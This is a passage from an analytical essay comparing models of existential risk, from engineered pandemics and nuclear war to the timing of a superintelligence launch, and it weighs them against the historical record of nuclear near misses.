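In Sotos's model, half of the surviving civilizations die in each period as long as the median lifetime, so only one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 periods. Sotos notes that this could account for the Great Filter, Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into civilizations that spread through space. But E and P would have to stay the same for all 80 periods. Even if the median is 39 years, that is over 3,000 years, which is far longer than people have known about germs.

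Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already made a more extreme version of this argument. He holds that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, then destroy itself when some individual designs an "omnicidal pathogen". His parameters, as Sotos restates them, imply about 1,000 releases a year. If every release were lethal, the median survival time would be six hours. For the median to reach a century, only about seven releases in a million could succeed, and a typical civilization would survive more than 100,000 attacks before one destroyed it. Neither is a believable picture of human society, although Cooper's general point doesn't depend on the exact number. He also discusses ways to prevent bioterrorism, particularly in the short term, which suggests he thinks humanity has some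 chance of surviving.

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is weak evidence for either model, since it could have many other explanations, such as life rarely getting started. If the explanation is that nearly all civilizations destroy themselves with biotechnology, that would weaken the hope that a superintelligence will save humanity. It would mean that civilizations usually either die before they can build an aligned superintelligence or build one and die anyway.

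### When more people get the means

In a draft from November 2018, Shovelain and Turchin object to Sotos's assumption that E is constant. Technology gets cheaper, so more people can afford dangerous equipment every year, and the equipment gets more powerful. They conclude that the chance of a global catastrophe would go from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which they thought could start as early as the 2020s.

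Suppose each group with access to the technology has one chance in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe in a year. If there are always 100 groups, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent after a century and reaches 95 per cent only after 3,000 years. If the number of groups instead starts at one and doubles every two years, the chance is about 1.5 per cent after ten years and 99 per cent after twenty.

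This calculation has two mistakes. The formula multiplies the latest number of groups by all the years that have passed, as if there had always been that many. It also makes the number double every 1.4 years instead of every two. With both mistakes corrected, the rise from 1.5 to 99 per cent starts later and takes about sixteen years, which still supports the main point that the danger arrives very suddenly under exponential growth. Exponential growth also means that moderate improvements in safety delay the disaster only briefly. If every group became ten times more careful, the disaster would come less than seven years later.

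But the number of people with the means of attack can't keep doubling forever. If it were 180,000 today and doubled every two years, it would pass the world's present population in about 31 years. The model also leaves out defences, which get cheaper too. If vaccines and germ detectors improved as fast as the means of attack, the rate might not rise at all.

Shovelain and Turchin also suggest that a smaller catastrophe might halt technological progress before larger ones become possible, without killing everyone. This could fail if the number of dangerous groups grew so quickly that many smaller disasters struck at once. Even if it worked, humanity would be badly hurt, but the possibility means that a rising rate need not end in extinction.

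They propose a global system to control access to dangerous technology. They consider international agreements and monitoring by narrow AI, but think the best candidate is a singleton based on superintelligent AI, though they warn that creating one carries significant risks. Their preference for a singleton is a political judgement that doesn't follow from the model, in which anything that reduces the number of dangerous groups or the risk from each of them would work.

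### Buying safety

In these models, people see the danger grow and do nothing about it. Economists usually expect people to react, and Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth* applied this idea to extinction. His later paper with Trammell builds on it. The 2020 paper borrows from the environmental Kuznets curve, the theory that pollution rises as a country gets richer, then falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. The danger of extinction might rise and fall in the same way.

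Trammell and Aschenbrenner first set policy aside and let the rate of catastrophe depend only on the level of technology. Stagnating at a risky level is then eventually fatal, because the risk never falls. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The rate might be much lower at that level, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if that happened enough times, one would presumably end in catastrophe. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, but this helps only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safe. Nothing in this first model implies that it will.

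They then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for things such as pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, then:

- consumption is A × x;
- the yearly rate of catastrophe is c × A^α × x^β, where c is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds danger and β measures how well sacrifices reduce it.

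In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the rate and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends all of the gain on safety halves x, so it consumes as much as before and faces half the risk.

A poor society in this model gives up no consumption for safety, since people need the consumption and have less to lose. The yearly risk of extinction therefore rises by 2 per cent a year along with technology. Eventually people become rich enough that another car or holiday matters little to them and staying alive matters a lot, so they start to buy safety. With ordinary economic values for the other parameters, and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year today, the risk peaks in about 25 years and then declines. In the long run it falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, halving about every 170 years, but that is fast enough to keep the sum of the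 risk over all future years finite. In the model, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving forever without a superintelligence. A one-off jump of ten years in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result depends on two conditions. First, β must be larger than α. Otherwise, the only way to stop the danger from growing is to keep cutting consumption towards zero, which would itself destroy civilization. Second, people must lose interest in extra consumption quickly enough. Economists measure this with a number that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and the rate falls too slowly, as in the middle row of the table above. Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1, so that each doubling adds less than the one before. Estimates from studies of how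 people work, save and take risks are mostly above 1, and the example uses 1.5.

Nobody has comparable evidence for α and β, which represent how dangerous future inventions will be and how well people can protect themselves. Someone who believes in black balls can argue that α will be larger, at least for germs. Aschenbrenner found a similar limit in his 2020 paper, where catastrophe becomes unavoidable if risk grows too fast with the size of the economy and research yields too little.

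### Who is the planner?

The model has a single planner who sets policy for the whole of civilization. The planner doesn't have to be especially altruistic and discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, but it has no rivals. Yet rivalry is the main reason for thinking that ordinary institutions will fail. A commenter in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised this objection to an early version of the work, arguing that governments will pay for war and dangerous technology if they fear being conquered, however rich their citizens are. The United States, for example, kept its nuclear weapons as its people grew richer.

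Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume optimal policy, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. Their model therefore doesn't refute the institutions premise, but it does show that institutions able to act for everyone, even rather selfishly, don't need to be superintelligent to lower the rate.

Their result is also less clear if the danger comes from discovering technologies, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from having them. Complete stagnation is then safest, but if progress continues, speeding it up may raise, lower or not change the total risk. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, as long as some risky technology already exists. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 paper, found some common objections weak and some less common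 ones strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of that paper.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a world run by transformative AI in which everyone is rich but nobody spends money on reducing the risk of extinction. In one version, the annual extinction rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount every year if the economy grows at a constant rate. If the extinction rate started at zero and rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, humanity would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving one century, a 14 per cent chance of surviving two and a 1 per cent chance of surviving three.

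Knowledge could also bring the rate down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to AI development. A pause stops the step risk, while the state risk of living with existing systems falls as researchers learn how to make them safe. In its example, a year of safety research cuts later risk to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If researchers could keep up that pace, even an endless pause would add only about as much risk as one year at the starting rate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that going slowly also has a drawback, because people spend more months exposed to each system. These numbers are illustrative and concern AI, not germs. If safety research worked as well on other dangers, the same kind of decline would be enough to defeat the persistence premise, but it might not be enough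 if discoveries got steadily harder to make.

### Is this a time of perils?

If the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there, humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it is. His paper *High risk, low reward* argues against the view that the risk is very high, say 20 per cent a century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. If the risk stays that high, a world saved this century will probably be destroyed in a later one. Thorstad shows that if every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous, halving this century's risk is worth as much as half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

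A short time of perils would change that. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 16 centuries of human life. But if the danger lasted twenty centuries, the same cut would be worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. So these pessimists need the risk to fall soon and very far. Thorstad examines three reasons why it might.

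The risk could fall if humanity becomes wiser. Sagan and Ord both hope for this, but Thorstad complains that they say little about how it would happen. He considers unity as an example. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, and so at most twenty times as much reason to care about extinction. That seems too pessimistic about unity, because a world government would also end arms races between countries, which could reduce the risk even if nobody cared more about extinction than they do now.

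Thorstad thinks economic growth is among the best reasons to expect a time of perils, but he finds two problems with Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper. In its model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction are afraid of technologies such as engineered germs and AI. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also be used to cause an impact. Thorstad also argues that societies won't spend the right amount on safety, because it benefits the whole world and each country would prefer to let the others pay, and because voters and politicians rarely look far beyond the next election.

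Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model is robust to his criticism. They have dealt with the point about consumption, since danger now rises directly with technology. But the objection about spending still applies, because the planner still chooses the best policy.

The last of the three, space settlement, would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk at only one in 10,000 for the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. Thorstad doubts that a hostile superintelligence able to conquer the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but people won't reach those stars for millennia.

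If Thorstad is right, someone who believes that the risk is now 20 per cent a century should expect it to stay high, and a constant 20 per cent leaves about an 11 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. This supports the persistence premise only for people who already think the risk is high. Thorstad doesn't argue that it is, and his arguments are equally compatible with a risk that is low and has always been low. In a footnote, he sets aside the idea that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. For anyone who accepts his other arguments and still thinks the risk is high, AI is the only remaining route to safety, which is very nearly the necessity claim.

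### Aligned AI as the way out

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, took up that route in a report by David Bernard. It quotes one writer who expects a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because people will kill themselves with synthetic biology. Bernard lists 18 premises that someone might need in order to believe that aligned AI will end the time of perils and that preventing extinction is therefore overwhelmingly valuable. He offers them as placeholders, not as a strict logical argument. Many concern the value of the future, such as whether animals and digital minds will have good lives, and are irrelevant to whether humans survive. These five are relevant:

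- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also removes the risk from misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actors ever control an AI that does what its developers want.
- There are no unknown dangers that it fails to foresee.

Each of these premises could be false. An AI might be unable to prevent wars between great powers, and it could make them more likely by speeding up an arms race. If germs are much easier to spread than to stop, the AI would have to prevent people from making them, and people might not accept the surveillance this required. Its builders might also have to limit its capabilities so much to keep it aligned that it couldn't prevent extinction. Another premise is that the other dangers won't kill everyone before aligned AI exists.

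If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038 per cent. At 75 per cent each, it would be 0.56 per cent. Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously, because people can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. The premises are also correlated, since an AI that can solve every other danger can probably stop a misaligned AI too. If the five premises about survival alone were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 3 per cent at 50 per cent each and 24 per cent at 75 per cent each, but correlation would make it higher, perhaps much higher.

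Even if all five are true, they show only that aligned AI would be enough to end the danger. Bernard mentions space settlement and advanced technology other than AI as alternatives, and aligned AI is necessary only if all of these would fail.

The survival formula also applies to the premise that the AI stays aligned indefinitely. A guardian AI that removed every other danger, but had a one in 10,000 chance each year of turning on humanity, would leave a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. After that the odds would keep falling towards zero, as they do for a world of careless geneticists. To save humanity for good, the guardian's failure rate would have to keep falling too. Defenders of the premise would then have to explain why a machine's failure rate can fall towards zero while that of human institutions, which can learn from mistakes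 and build in checks, cannot.

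## Models of when the gamble on superintelligence pays

Even a perfect guardian would help only if humanity survived its launch. Several models compare this transition risk with the danger of waiting. Binder published the simplest in 2021, and it has only three quantities:

- r is the background extinction rate;
- q is the transition risk if people launched superintelligence now;
- g is the share of the remaining transition risk that safety research removes each year.

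Waiting another year brings a chance r that humanity dies out first. That loses something only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost of waiting is r × (1 − q). The benefit is that the transition risk falls by g × q. People should keep waiting while the benefit is larger, and launch when the two are equal:

q = r / (r + g)

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and the transition risk starts at 50 per cent, the results are:

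| Background extinction rate | Launch when the transition risk reaches | Years of waiting | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 9% | 17 | 77% |
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 39 | 95% |
| One in a million a year | 0.001% | 108 | 99.99% |

The launch risk worth taking is about 9,000 times higher in the top row than in the bottom row, and only the background rate differs between them. Sotos's model of geneticists gives a rate of 0.018 to 1.8 per cent a year, depending on a probability that nobody has measured. For rates in that range, Binder's formula would justify a launch risk of 0.2 to 15 per cent.

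Slow research also makes larger gambles worthwhile, because each year of waiting reduces the launch risk by less. If research removed only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year would justify a 9 per cent launch risk, but only after waiting 170 years.

### What a constant rate assumes

If research makes no progress, g is zero and the formula gives a q of 100 per cent. People should then launch however dangerous the system is, provided it has any chance of working. This extreme result follows from the assumption that the background rate never falls, which makes extinction certain without a launch.

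Binder's model can't be evidence that preventing human-caused extinction requires an aligned superintelligence, because it assumes most of that claim. In the model, the danger persists at a constant rate and only superintelligence can end it.

Suppose instead that the background rate starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, which gives humanity an 82 per cent chance of surviving forever without superintelligence. It is still best to wait 39 years before launching, because the rate hasn't changed by then, and the overall chance of success is still 95 per cent. So the same launch date is best whether superintelligence is needed to prevent otherwise certain extinction or only raises humanity's chances from 82 to 95 per cent.

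The difference between a constant and a falling background rate matters if safety research can never reduce the transition risk below 20 per cent. If the rate is constant, people should still launch, because launching gives them an 80 per cent chance of long-term survival and they have none otherwise. If the rate halves every century, they should never launch, because their chance of survival is 82 per cent without launching and at most 80 per cent with it.

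Binder also points out that governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch a superintelligence once the transition risk fell to 9 per cent, even if humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1 per cent. Better safety techniques could then backfire. If a new technique cut the transition risk from 15 to 5 per cent, a government that had been holding back would launch, and everyone would face a 5 per cent risk that waiting could have reduced.

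### Comparing AI with other dangers

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. McAleese took estimates of the other risks from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The risks that build up steadily, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, add only about 0.003 per cent a year. If those were the only other risks, people could wait a thousand years with little added risk.

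McAleese added up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-caused dangers besides AI and got a total risk of about 8 per cent this century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. McAleese concluded that if the other risks are higher than the AI risk, or rising, hurrying to build superintelligence might reduce the total risk.

But the decision to wait another year depends on how much risk that year adds and removes, not on the totals. Spread evenly over a century, 8 per cent is less than 0.1 per cent a year, while McAleese expects a year of research to remove one percentage point. On these figures, waiting a year removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds, even though the two totals are similar.

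The risks might not be spread evenly over time. If a terrible new weapon were due in ten years, it could make sense to have an aligned superintelligence ready in nine. McAleese considers this option but notes that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. Delaying the weapon instead would avoid that problem.

A reviewer doubted that cutting the transition risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would be as easy as cutting it from 50 to 49. McAleese had assumed that a growing number of researchers would make up for the problems getting harder, but later added a version in which progress slows. If research removes 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the risk still falls by one percentage point in the first year, but by less in each later year. Under Binder's formula, the best time to launch is then after about 120 years, when the transition risk has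 fallen to about 4 per cent.

The same reviewer asked why an aligned superintelligence would reduce every other risk to nearly zero. McAleese replied that this follows from the definition, since an aligned system isn't itself a danger and a superintelligent one is powerful enough to deal with the other risks, but a definition can't guarantee that outcome. Another reader suggested that governments whose interests clashed with those of an aligned but only moderately superhuman AI might go to war against it.

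### A patient with forty years to live

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery. It reaches much bolder conclusions because it counts the ordinary deaths of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years.

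If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. His formula is almost the same as Binder's, but it replaces the background extinction rate with an individual's yearly chance of dying, 2.5 per cent. If safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

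These answers depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. In the basic model, if the risk is 50 per cent and research makes no progress, launching at once is best. If people also value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, never launching is best, because most of the extra centuries then count for very little.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after someone builds a system capable of becoming superintelligent, when researchers can study that system and use it in their work. A pause at that point would therefore be worth more than an equally long pause earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then typically wait a few months or years before fully deploying it. In many of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development.

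### Why ageing drives the result

These models don't show that humanity will go extinct without superintelligence. Suppose the background extinction rate is 0.1 per cent a year, and superintelligence eliminates it but does nothing about ageing. A person's yearly chance of dying falls from 2.5 to 2.4 per cent, which adds less than two years to life expectancy. The threshold, meaning the highest launch risk worth taking, is then 4 per cent. If human-caused extinction were impossible but superintelligence cured ageing, the threshold would still be about 97 per cent.

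The model also gives extinction no more weight than other outcomes with the same expected number of deaths. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. But in the second case about 250 million people would survive and could have descendants.

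A reader argued that hardly anyone would agree to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people in a lottery differently from letting technology continue. His point about ethics is fair, but a paper about preventing extinction would have to treat the two outcomes very differently.

Bostrom set aside the analysis of existential risk, which he says might never get done. It would need an estimate of the background extinction rate and some view of how that rate will change, and the published models depend on neither.

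The paper doesn't show that people need superintelligence to live longer. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing, and Bostrom agrees that this would change the answer. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that progress has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He added that if people could somehow become "both individually and collectively safe", the interests of those now alive would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

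### Objections to Bostrom's gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees with Bostrom that an aligned superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives. But he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly considers how long and how well they live rather than what they want. He expects that most ordinary people would think it crazy to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

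Bostrom answered similar objections from other readers in an online discussion of the paper. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the standpoint of existing people all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view. He also argued that although concern for children favours waiting, people's concern for their elderly parents favours hurrying.

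The two may well cancel out, but that still leaves the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now living is dead. Even a weak version of this wish makes the best delay much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and research removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk of extinction would be about 6 per cent after 11 years, compared with 19 per cent after eight months, and people could still expect to live for about a thousand years.

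Another commenter, habryka, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the species on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments mostly look after their present citizens and spend much less on things like nuclear waste than on current comforts. This is true, but as habryka answered, caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there aren't any.

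Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom told Kulveit that people can analyse a choice without settling who should make it, just as they can estimate the odds of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. But the comparison fails when people disagree, because a patient can refuse surgery, while nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

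Some outcomes could be worse than death. One reader worried that powerful people would align a superintelligence to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models don't include this possibility, and living an extra thousand years would make it worse.

Häggström also objects to how people will use the paper. He calls its limited standpoint a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom say he was only doing calculations if anyone calls the conclusions reckless. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he accepted in the discussion that people might well quote it carelessly. Bostrom also said it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable". However, the paper's first table is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so its own wording would be partly to blame for such misreadings.

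### How much risk is wealth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies a gamble for prosperity. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides in advance how long to run the AI. It should stop when a year of life is worth about ten times what a person consumes in that year, because another year's growth is then no longer worth the danger.

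How soon that happens depends on γ, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's measure of how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. This would carry a one in three chance of human extinction, but if people survived, they would be about 50 times richer. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Jones as calling this result surprising.

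Jones finds that if γ is 2 or more, the total risk worth taking drops to 2 per cent or less. The paper's conclusions about growth therefore depend heavily on γ, which describes human preferences, and nobody has tested the existing estimates of it on a fiftyfold increase in wealth.

If AI also halved death rates, even a society with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 per cent. Jones reasons that people are equally dead whether cancer or AI kills them, so they should care about their total risk of dying. The same effect drives Bostrom's results, and it has little to do with whether humanity would otherwise die out.

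The basic version of Jones's model also assumes that growth stops completely when people switch the AI off. Houlden (2024) extends the paper under the same title, adding ordinary growth without AI and the option of pausing to make AI safer. Both additions make stopping more attractive, since people who stop no longer give up all further progress.

### When nobody controls the launch

In all these models, one decision-maker chooses the launch date for everyone. In reality, several companies and governments could each launch a superintelligence, and if one waits, another may go first. According to economic theory, it is normally better to delay an investment when its results are very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development despite acknowledging that AI might cause a global catastrophe. David Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025) explains this as a race to be first.

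Binder's formula shows how a race could create nearly all of the apparent need for a quick launch. If the background extinction rate is 0.1 per cent a year, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival launches a system that kills everyone, the yearly risk of waiting is 5.1 per cent. A careful developer who can't stop the rival should then launch once the transition risk falls to 34 per cent, instead of waiting for 1 per cent. If a treaty stopped the rival, the developer should go back to waiting for 1 per cent.

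## What the historical record shows

The models of extinction and launch dates all need a background extinction rate, which the modelers mostly had to guess. History is the obvious source of a better estimate. People have been able to do enormous damage to civilization since 1945 and so far have not done it, but eighty years is a short record for estimating that rate.

### What eighty years without nuclear war prove

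At the start of the nuclear age, many people expected nuclear war to come quickly unless the world banned the bomb or put it under international control. Governments did neither. Yet, as Avey (2023) points out, nobody has launched a nuclear strike since 1945, and nuclear-armed states have very rarely fought even conventional wars with each other.

If the yearly rate of nuclear war is μ, the chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−μt). For eighty years this gives:

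| Yearly rate of nuclear war | Chance of eighty years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The record therefore rules out an annual rate of 10 per cent, and anything above about 3.7 per cent would be surprising. But a rate of 1 per cent, which makes a nuclear war more likely than not within a century, fits the record quite well. Someone who initially thought 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now favour 0.1 per cent by only about two to one.

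The calculation also unrealistically treats every year as equally dangerous. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If 1962 carried a risk of one in three and every other year carried none, the chance of avoiding war would be 67 per cent. We can't tell from eighty years without nuclear war whether the risk was small and constant or concentrated in a few weeks.

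A nuclear war also might not cause human extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, suppose for illustration that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity through nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. On that assumption, a 3.7 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war means a one in 27,000 chance of extinction a year, and humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting almost 19,000 years. If one war in ten caused extinction, humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting less than 200 years. Nobody has measured the proportion of nuclear wars that would cause extinction, and it affects the risk as much as the rate of war does.

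### Two hundred thousand years of natural danger

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the same formula to natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, for which the record is much longer because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They conclude that the yearly chance of natural extinction is likely below one in 87,000, since at any higher rate humans would have had less than a one in ten chance of lasting this long. It is almost certainly below one in 14,000, since at that rate the chance would have been one in a million. Applying the same two tests to eighty years without nuclear war gives upper limits on its yearly chance of about one in 35 and one in six.

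Other evidence is consistent with the natural bound. Mammal species die out at rates well below it, and asteroids more than 5 kilometres wide hit Earth only about once every six million years. The most severe volcanic eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

The bound does not apply to the risk from new technology, because it covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. A scientist doing the calculation in 1944, a year before the first nuclear explosion, would have got the same answer.

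Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-caused risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit this is more speculative. They multiply Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of nuclear war, one in three, by a one in a thousand chance that such a war would cause extinction. This gives a risk of extinction in 1962 of about one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious natural bound. But 1962 was the most dangerous year they could have chosen. Averaged over eighty years, the same risk is about one in 240,000 a year, well below the bound, so the case for a high background extinction rate has to rest mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

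### Nobody remembers being extinct

A well-known objection to learning anything from survival is that people can't look back on their own extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find that they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort their bound. They supposed that after a species appears, it must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step comes by chance at a constant rate, the bound rises by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is, because a high extinction rate leaves little time for it. If species like ours usually died out within a thousand years, the few that developed science would have done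 so very quickly, and they would find about a thousand years of history behind them instead of the 200,000 we find.

The bound fails only if science must take nearly 200,000 years to develop, with practically no chance of developing sooner. They find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the pace of development does not seem to have been fixed.

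Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record needs no correction. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, where a supervolcano could have ended all life before he was born, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Both study the Earth's rocks and find no fatal eruption. Jill could have found one, whereas Jack would never have been born to find it. But they have the same evidence about volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk. If the long quiet record is good evidence for Jill that fatal eruptions are rare, it is also good evidence for Jack.

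Thomas also argues that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a mistake in the earlier test by taking it for granted that humans lasted long enough to do science, then asking what the rest of the record added. In his view, lasting that long is itself evidence that the danger is low.

In a forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened under the same title, a commenter called trammell gave an example in which the yearly risk of a fatal eruption is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent. After surviving one year, people should lower the probability of the higher risk to about 36 per cent, exactly as they would if they were estimating the risk of rain after a dry year. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that with two inhabited planets and one disputed rule for reasoning about observers, this probability would be 38.5 per cent. They eventually agreed that a strong effect would require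 a very odd rule, under which people compare themselves only with others at the same stage of history.

Thomas's argument seems right, and the objection is weak for nuclear war in any case, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of survivors to remember them. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence, and its main limitation is that it covers only eighty years.

### Near misses

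Near misses might be more informative than quiet years. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, describe 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they think someone came close to using nuclear weapons. These are some of them:

| Date | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, and its captain, thinking war might have begun, talked of firing back | Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders |
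| 27 October 1962 | An American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and American fighters with nuclear missiles took off to escort it home | The Soviet fighters chasing it had to refuel, and the pilot glided to safety |
| November 1962 | Western intelligence received a signal it had arranged with the spy Oleg Penkovsky to warn of a Soviet attack | The officer who handled it guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky, and did not pass on the warning |
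| 9 November 1979 | A training tape made American computers show a massive Soviet attack | Officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected no missiles |
| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles and reported a false alarm |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack | They tracked it until they could see that it was heading away from Russia |

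The outcome of the submarine incident depended on both rules and chance. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) recounts that the Soviet navy had sent four submarines, all of which could launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow. On three of them, the captain and the political officer could decide together. On B-59, a third senior officer also had to agree. Moscow knew that the Americans planned to drop practice charges, but nobody had told the crews.

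Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, because individuals often prevented disaster by ignoring protocol. Tertrais (2017) disagrees in *“On the brink”—really?*. He examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, and found that the people in charge had almost always been careful and that none of the incidents had come very close to war. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

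They disagree partly about what counts as luck. If most officers in Petrov's position would have done what he did, human judgment was a working safeguard in the Soviet system, but if only one in three would have, the world was lucky. Nobody can rerun that night with different officers to find out, and Ćirković remarks that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, still wants security scholars to take luck seriously, because ignoring it makes people overconfident in their ability to manage nuclear crises.

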